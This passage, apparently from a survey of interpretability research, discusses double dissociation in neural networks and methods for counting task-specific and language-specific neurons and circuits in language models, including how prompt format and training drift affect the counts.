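No control matched the learned matrix for its network. The random matrices show that stretching alone doesn't cause the dissociation. The shuffled answers are a weaker test than they seem, because the network's activity contains little that could predict them. The pairs of related tasks are a better test because they gave the search real information to use, and it still didn't match the learned matrix.

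In the motion-and-colour networks, a standard method also found a single direction for motion and another for colour. Each predicted its signal well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76), but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so a direction can predict a signal without being necessary for the judgement. Impairing the judgements required removing the larger blocks, with around 15 directions each. Because the index measures damage to the network's answers, it is evidence that the network uses the directions in these blocks, at least when it performs one task at a time.

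Saha and colleagues used a weaker test for image and language models. They trained the blocks on examples that share one property and differ in another, such as photographs of one scene in different artistic styles. They then checked which property an image shared with its nearest neighbours in each block. When the blocks were sets of neurons in Swin-Base, an image model, neighbours in the style block matched the image's style only 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7.2 for rotated directions and 16.1 for general linear ones. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. The pattern was similar for grammar and meaning in language models.

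With randomly assigned labels, the Swin-Base ratios stayed near 1. The method also failed to separate an image's content from the category of the digit it showed, which is the correct result because the content determines the category. But sorting examples correctly shows only that a block contains the information. As a next step, Saha and colleagues suggest behavioural tests, such as removing the content block and checking whether object recognition suffers.

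### Double dissociation without separate modules

An old dispute in neuropsychology also applies to the index. When one patient can do task 1 but not task 2, and another shows the reverse, neuropsychologists have traditionally inferred that the brain has a module for each task. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged this inference with an artificial network that reads words.

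*Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that converts written words to their meanings through feed-forward connections, then refines the result through recurrent connections. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they make better use of the recurrent connections and depend less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mainly harms abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly harms concrete words. Yet neither set of connections is a module for one kind of word, since both kinds use both sets.

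Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the disagreement is mostly about terminology. The two sets of connections do different jobs, which is a form of modularity, though not one with a separate module for each category of word. Bullinaria also dismisses some earlier examples of double dissociation in distributed networks because those networks were so small that individual neurons acted as modules.

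This reply also distinguishes strong from weak double dissociations. Suppose light damage leaves accuracy at 90 percent on task 1 and 70 percent on task 2, while heavy damage leaves 20 and 50 percent. This double dissociation is weak. Each task has the higher accuracy once, but both could depend on a single resource, with accuracy on task 1 staying high at first and then dropping suddenly. In a strong double dissociation, each task also does better under a different kind of damage. For example, accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 might be 90 and 20 percent after one kind of damage, and 20 and 90 percent after the other.

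The index used for the recurrent networks excludes the weak kind. If one ablation is worse than the other for both tasks, its collateral loss on one task is larger than the other ablation's selective loss on that task. The difference in the formula is then negative, and the index is 0. In the example, starting from perfect accuracy, the selective losses are 80 and 30 points and the collateral losses are 10 and 50, so the difference is 30 − 50 = −20.

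Even a strong double dissociation is not conclusive evidence of modularity. Bullinaria concludes in later work that it seems to require some form of modularity, but *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes an exception. General damage to a single distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular words, because frequency and regularity both make a word more resistant to damage.

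Selecting extreme cases is another source of error. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism to the tails of a bell curve. If an experimenter damages a network at random many times, a few cases will do unusual harm to task 1 and a few will do unusual harm to task 2. One of each, presented together, will look like a double dissociation. It therefore matters that none of the 100 random matrices per network came close to the learned one.

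Plaut's objection still applies to the directions found in tanh networks. An index of 0.47 means that Anti and DM1 depend on the two blocks to different degrees. Each block might serve only its own task, or the blocks might carry out two processes that both tasks use unequally. Testing the blocks on the other nine tasks would help distinguish these possibilities, as it did for the clusters that served a whole family of tasks.

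### What a count of neurons still measures

Even when two tasks use separate directions in the network's activity, the count of exclusive neurons still correctly measures how far the tasks share neurons. It predicts what happens when someone deletes neurons to save computation, or when a fault disables them. Removing a direction saves no computation, because every neuron stays in place and the experimenter has to correct the activity at every time step. Saha and colleagues also point out that exclusive neurons require less wiring, since a later circuit that uses one function has to connect only to that function's neurons.

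The count is less useful for predicting whether learning one task will interfere with another. In the 45-degree example, both neurons have the same activity in task A, so a basic training step on that task changes their weights to a given output by the same amount. In task B, their activities are equal and opposite, so the effects of the two changes on the output cancel. These changes therefore leave task B's output unchanged, even though the tasks share both neurons and both weights. The cancellation depends on the directions being perpendicular, and training methods that scale each weight's step separately can prevent it.

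Shared neurons become a problem again if both tasks run at once. A tanh neuron is only about 7 percent as sensitive to small changes in its input when that input is near 2 as when it is near 0. A strong signal from task B can therefore make the neuron almost insensitive to task A, even if the two signals lie along perpendicular directions. The recurrent networks performed one task per trial, so their dissociations don't show whether the tasks would stay separate if they ran together.

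## Language models: counting neurons and components by task

A language model reads a text, the prompt, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Unlike the what-and-where networks, it has no separate outputs for each task, and unlike the recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks, it has no separate input for each. It uses the same list of probabilities whether it is adding two numbers or choosing the right verb form. Every neuron has some path to that list, so tracing connections back from the outputs would attribute every neuron to every task.

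The experimenter has to define a task as a set of prompts. A neuron belongs to the task if it is active on those prompts, or if changing its activity on them changes the answer. Either way, the number of neurons counted depends on how the experimenter wrote the prompts as well as on the ability they are meant to test.

### Neurons for 46 tasks

The broadest count of this kind comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They defined 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". The score of neuron i is

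$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

where z_i is the neuron's activity and 𝓛 measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative one. The first factor is input-side evidence, since it shows whether the neuron responds to the difference between the prompts. The second is output-side evidence, since it shows whether the neuron affects the answer. Their product estimates what would happen if the neuron's activity on one prompt replaced its activity on the other.

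Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The average IoU between two tasks was 12.9 percent within the same domain and 3.0 percent across domains, both far above the 0.05 percent expected by chance. For sets of equal size, two tasks therefore share about 23 percent of their selected neurons within a domain and 6 percent across domains.

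The difference in overlap within and across domains depends on the cut-off. With 5 percent of the neurons selected for each task, the IoU is 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 across them. The neurons most important to a task are thus the most specific to its domain, while lower-ranked neurons are used in many tasks.

To test the selection, Han and colleagues changed the activity of one task's neurons while the model performed another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. Formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and has the largest effect, which raises the same-domain average. If the four domains counted equally, that average would be 19.1 points.

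The size of the effect also depends on how the neurons are changed. The main test gave each neuron the activity it would have had on the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Replacing the activity with its average only removes information. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for both methods in Qwen2.5-32B.

| Source of the neurons | Alternative activity: same domain / other domains | Average activity: same domain / other domains |
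|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 |

The effect is selective with both methods, but the models keep most of each ability when the neurons only lose their information. Selectivity is weakest for social reasoning, where the same-domain effect across the six models was not significantly larger than the effect on other domains.

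### What the prompts contribute

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so their neurons could overlap because of the topic instead of the reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the four domains and 0 is chance, the groups based on neurons scored 0.78. The best groups based on prompts, which used a model of sentence meaning, scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted higher overlap after they accounted for sentence similarity, but the effect was only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with cruder measures of similarity.

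These controls don't fully account for prompt format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a third case. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, show how much format can matter. They studied six models whose neurons are grouped into blocks called experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the expert's output, weighted by how strongly the router chose that expert.

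Two samples of multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared 67 percent of their top neurons, and two samples of text-generation prompts shared 61 percent. A multiple-choice sample and a text-generation sample on the same subject shared only 35 percent. An experimenter who compared multiple-choice questions on medicine with text-generation prompts on mathematics would therefore find many exclusive neurons that have nothing to do with either subject.

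The choice of prompts can affect how well a model works after neurons are removed. Zhou and colleagues removed half of one model's expert neurons, keeping those that scored highest on a chosen set of prompts. The remaining model scored 4 percent on a programming test when the prompts came from eleven domains, and 67 percent when they came from only the five domains that involve generating text.

Zhou and colleagues also counted exclusive neurons directly. They used nine sets of prompts, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons for each. Two samples from the same set shared 58 to 74 percent of their neurons, while samples from different sets shared 15 to 24 percent, so the domains have recognisably different neurons. On average, 28 to 40 percent of a set's neurons were exclusive to it. If the nine selections had been random and independent,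 about 60 percent would have been exclusive, so the domains share more neurons than chance would produce.

A broad task can also include a narrow one. Two of Han and colleagues' programming tasks are mixtures, and one of them includes conditional statements and loops, which are also separate tasks. A neuron that the model needs only for loops should then count as shared between the mixture and the loop task. The overlap between these tasks therefore comes partly from how they are defined, and adding a broad task to a study can turn exclusive neurons into shared ones without any change to the model.

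Some overlap exists before training. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) applied the same attribution method to Pythia-410M, a small language model, from the start of its training. Three of the tasks test whether the model matches "this" or "these" to a singular or plural noun. One uses regular nouns, one uses irregular nouns, and one puts an adjective before the noun. With random weights, the regular-noun and irregular-noun tasks already shared 15 percent of their top neurons, compared with 1 percent by chance. Each shared only about 3 percent with the adjective task, although all three test the same rule. Prompt structure can therefore produce both overlap and apparent separation in a network that can't do any of the tasks.

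Learning then increased the overlap between the first two tasks to more than 50 percent within about 80 training steps, mostly in two jumps. The physical tasks, which the model had barely begun to learn, showed almost no extra overlap within their domain. This fits a control by Han and colleagues. They tested GPT-2, which fails at the reasoning tasks, and found only the division between language and the rest. But GPT-2 is a less strict control than an untrained network, because it mostly gave the same answer to both prompts in a pair, which leaves little for the attribution method to measure.

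### When the neurons settle

The neurons that respond to a task can keep changing long after the model has learned it. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for", through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B. For each element, Wilam selected the 5 percent of neurons that responded most strongly to it, compared with the same word outside its grammatical role.

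Wilam could also measure how well the model had learned 16 elements whose grammar constrains the next token. The loss at those positions had mostly stopped falling after the first 4 percent of training. But for all 169 elements, the set of neurons was still changing at the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), after two trillion tokens. Only 14 percent of the neurons selected at the 4 percent mark were still in the final sets.

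Removing the current neurons had a larger effect as training progressed. It raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing a random set did at the first checkpoint, 0.25 at the 4 percent mark and 0.40 at the end. An increase of 0.40 nats lowers the model's typical probability for the correct token by about a third. When Wilam instead removed the old neurons from the final model, the effect was 0.14 nats, not clearly different from that of a random set. A list of task neurons from one checkpoint can therefore be nearly useless for editing a later one.

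Neurons move in and out of an element's set rather than being steadily replaced by new ones. Of the neurons that left a set, 57 percent later returned, compared with 17 percent of matched neurons that were outside the set at the same moment. Li and Li saw a similar pattern in the first 85 steps of Pythia's training, when 165 neurons formed a lasting core and 1,124 entered or left the shared set at least three times.

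The Python elements became more separated overall, even though the neurons belonging to each one kept changing. The number of neurons shared by two elements fell for 11,402 of the 14,196 pairs and rose for 1,868, counting only changes larger than the measurement noise.

These results complicate an earlier finding in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023). Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested how well each neuron's activity separated two classes of text in 576 small problems, covering word meanings, facts and language tasks such as judging sentiment. The top 1 percent of neurons for two problems overlapped more when the problems were of the same kind. In untrained models, the overlap was about 1 percent for every combination, as expected by chance.

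Zhang and colleagues then ranked neurons and experts by this ability at each checkpoint and compared the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15 percent of training for experts and about 75 percent for neurons. They concluded that a model's coarse modules form first and the functions of its individual neurons develop later.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that experts are more stable than neurons, but their results also show that neurons can keep changing even when the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.9. In OLMoE, one of the models whose training they followed, the median correlation was 0.94 between neighbouring checkpoints but only 0.34 between the first and last checkpoints of pretraining. Small changes accumulate, and the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints also depends on how often the developers saved them.

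The training schedule may also matter. OpenCoder was trained at a constant learning rate. In a short additional run with a falling rate, the neuron sets changed more slowly for all 169 elements, although the training data also changed. Zhou and colleagues found that neuron rankings barely changed in the last stages of training, after the model had learned to follow instructions.

Some neurons are more persistent. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) examined neurons with closely matching activity in five separately trained models and found that over 80 percent kept this property from one stage of training to the next. This doesn't contradict Wilam's result, because these neurons were identified by their match across models, not by being among the most responsive to a particular task.

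Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model needs its specialized experts. They added noise to the 10 percent of experts in the last four layers that best predicted the answers to four language tasks. Average accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points, to about chance. Performance also fell on five tasks not used to choose the experts. The experts were therefore important, but the test did not show that they served only the chosen tasks.

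### Neurons for one language

Different rules for identifying language-specific neurons can give very different counts in the same model. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared three rules on Llama-3.1-8B, using seven languages. The rules selected 4,587, 1,814 and 2,972 neurons.

The first of these rules comes from *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). Let r_k be the fraction of tokens in language k for which a neuron's activity is above zero. Dividing each r_k by their sum gives shares s_k, and the score is their entropy:

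$$H = -\sum_k s_k \ln s_k$$

The entropy is 0 if the neuron is active for only one language and ln 7 (about 1.95) if it is equally active for all seven. The rule excludes neurons that are not often active in any language, then selects those with low entropy.

A neuron can have low entropy without being exclusive to one language. A neuron that is active for 40 percent of Chinese tokens and 2 percent of tokens in each of the other six languages has an entropy of 0.95. A neuron that is equally active for Chinese and Japanese and inactive for the others has an entropy of 0.69, so the rule ranks the shared neuron as more specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method selects the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy and calls them specific even if several languages share them.

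The result also depends on which languages are compared, as *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) notes. Without Japanese, the shared neuron in the example would have an entropy of 0 and look exclusive to Chinese.

The 2026 rule uses a neuron's full range of activity, not just whether it is above zero. For each pair of languages, it measures how much the neuron's activity distributions overlap. It then splits the languages into two groups so that the highest overlap between any two languages in different groups is as low as possible. If that overlap is below a cut-off, the rule assigns the neuron to the languages in the smaller group.

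The new rule found neurons for English that the older rules had missed, including some whose activity for English is distinctive but negative. Replacing the activity of these newly found neurons with their average for the other languages raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats. Doing the same to the English neurons selected by the other two rules had no measurable effect. Averaged over the seven languages, replacing the activity of the new rule's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to their own language as replacing that of the entropy rule's neurons.

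Part of that advantage comes from comparing sets of different sizes. With equal numbers of neurons, the new rule's ratio of intended to unintended damage on Llama was 4 to 8 times that of the entropy rule, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times that of the third rule, a refinement of the entropy rule.

The new rule assigns almost no neurons to Chinese alone. Changing those few neurons raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.01 nats. Changing 232 neurons that the rule assigned to Chinese and Japanese together raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 nats on Japanese. A count of exclusive neurons alone would have left out most of the neurons the model depends on for Chinese.

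The neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese may respond to script, since these are the only two of the seven languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. The rule assigns a neuron to the smaller group of languages, so even a neuron that responds only to Latin letters would be assigned to Chinese and Japanese. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that script generally influences such models more than linguistic structure does. Adding Korean, or one language written in two scripts, would help to show whether script is the cause.

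### Components shared by two tasks

The third kind of count compares the circuits for different tasks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concern the form of language, such as grammar, and five concern its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for the other group, which suggests separation, but they also overlapped little with one another, so there was no sign of a common language module.

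Hanna and colleagues got a different answer from another test, in which they kept only one task's circuit and measured how well it performed another task. Circuits did better on other tasks of their own type, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other type. The two tests may disagree because overlap counts every part equally, so two circuits can share a few essential parts and still have a low overlap.

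Han and colleagues, by contrast, found more overlap among language tasks (an IoU of 9.9 percent) than between language and other domains (1.0 percent). Hanna and colleagues compared larger components and the connections between them, whereas Han and colleagues counted neurons. Their eight language tasks also include three versions of the same agreement rule, which probably raises the average overlap among language tasks.

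*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) had earlier found far more sharing between two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and giving the colour of an object from a list. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78 percent of their attention heads and worked in largely the same way. The tasks differ in wording, but both require the model to pick one item from several in the prompt.

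Overlap figures are hard to compare when they count units of different sizes. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons. Two random circuits of 26 heads would share 18 percent of their heads on average, while two random sets of 26 neurons would share less than 0.1 percent of their neurons. Tasks that share units may still use separate directions, as Saha and colleagues found for grammar and meaning.

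Silencing the neurons counted for a task doesn't always harm performance. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studied neurons associated with roles in a sentence, such as the agent, who performs the action, in models with up to 57 million parameters. Silencing the agent neurons harmed performance in the smaller models but improved it in the larger ones, where neurons for one role also interfered with other roles.

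### A tree of tasks

The counts described so far require the experimenter to decide what the tasks are. One proposal is to draw a tree that places two tasks close together if they share much of their computation in the model. Such a tree could show which abilities are too closely linked to remove separately. It could also help researchers decide how broadly to define a task, such as arithmetic as a whole or addition alone.

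Several measures of distance are possible, including how similarly two tasks would change the weights in training and how much practice on one helps with the other. A version based on ablation silences each component in turn and records the change in performance on every task. If v_A and v_B list these changes for tasks A and B, the distance is

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{v_A \cdot v_B}{\|v_A\|\,\|v_B\|}$$

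Suppose silencing each of three components in turn raises the loss by 4, 1 and 0 on addition, by 2, 0.5 and 0 on subtraction, and by 0, 1 and 4 on a grammar task. The distance between addition and subtraction is 0, because they depend on the components in the same proportions, while the distance between addition and grammar is 0.94. A program builds the tree by joining the closest tasks first, then joining the resulting groups.

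Han and colleagues similarly built a tree from their overlap scores. When they cut it into four branches, the branches largely matched the four domains, giving the score of 0.78. The tree has the same weaknesses as the overlap scores, so tasks that share a template may end up on the same branch for that reason alone.

A tree also gives each task only one position. A word problem about money needs both reading and arithmetic, so placing it with the reading tasks, for example, hides its link to the arithmetic tasks. Overlapping groups would describe such a task better.

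The proposal includes a test of distance measures on a problem with known structure. A small network receives a string of bits, some of which select a task. Each task is a logical function of the remaining bits. The experimenter can make some tasks share an intermediate step, such as finding whether the same five bits contain an odd number of ones, and then check whether the tree groups those tasks.

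The measure could still be right despite a mismatch, because a network may not reuse a step that two tasks share. Csordás and colleagues found that their networks learned largely separate weights for two identical additions. A tree drawn from those networks should place the two additions far apart, even though they are the same task.
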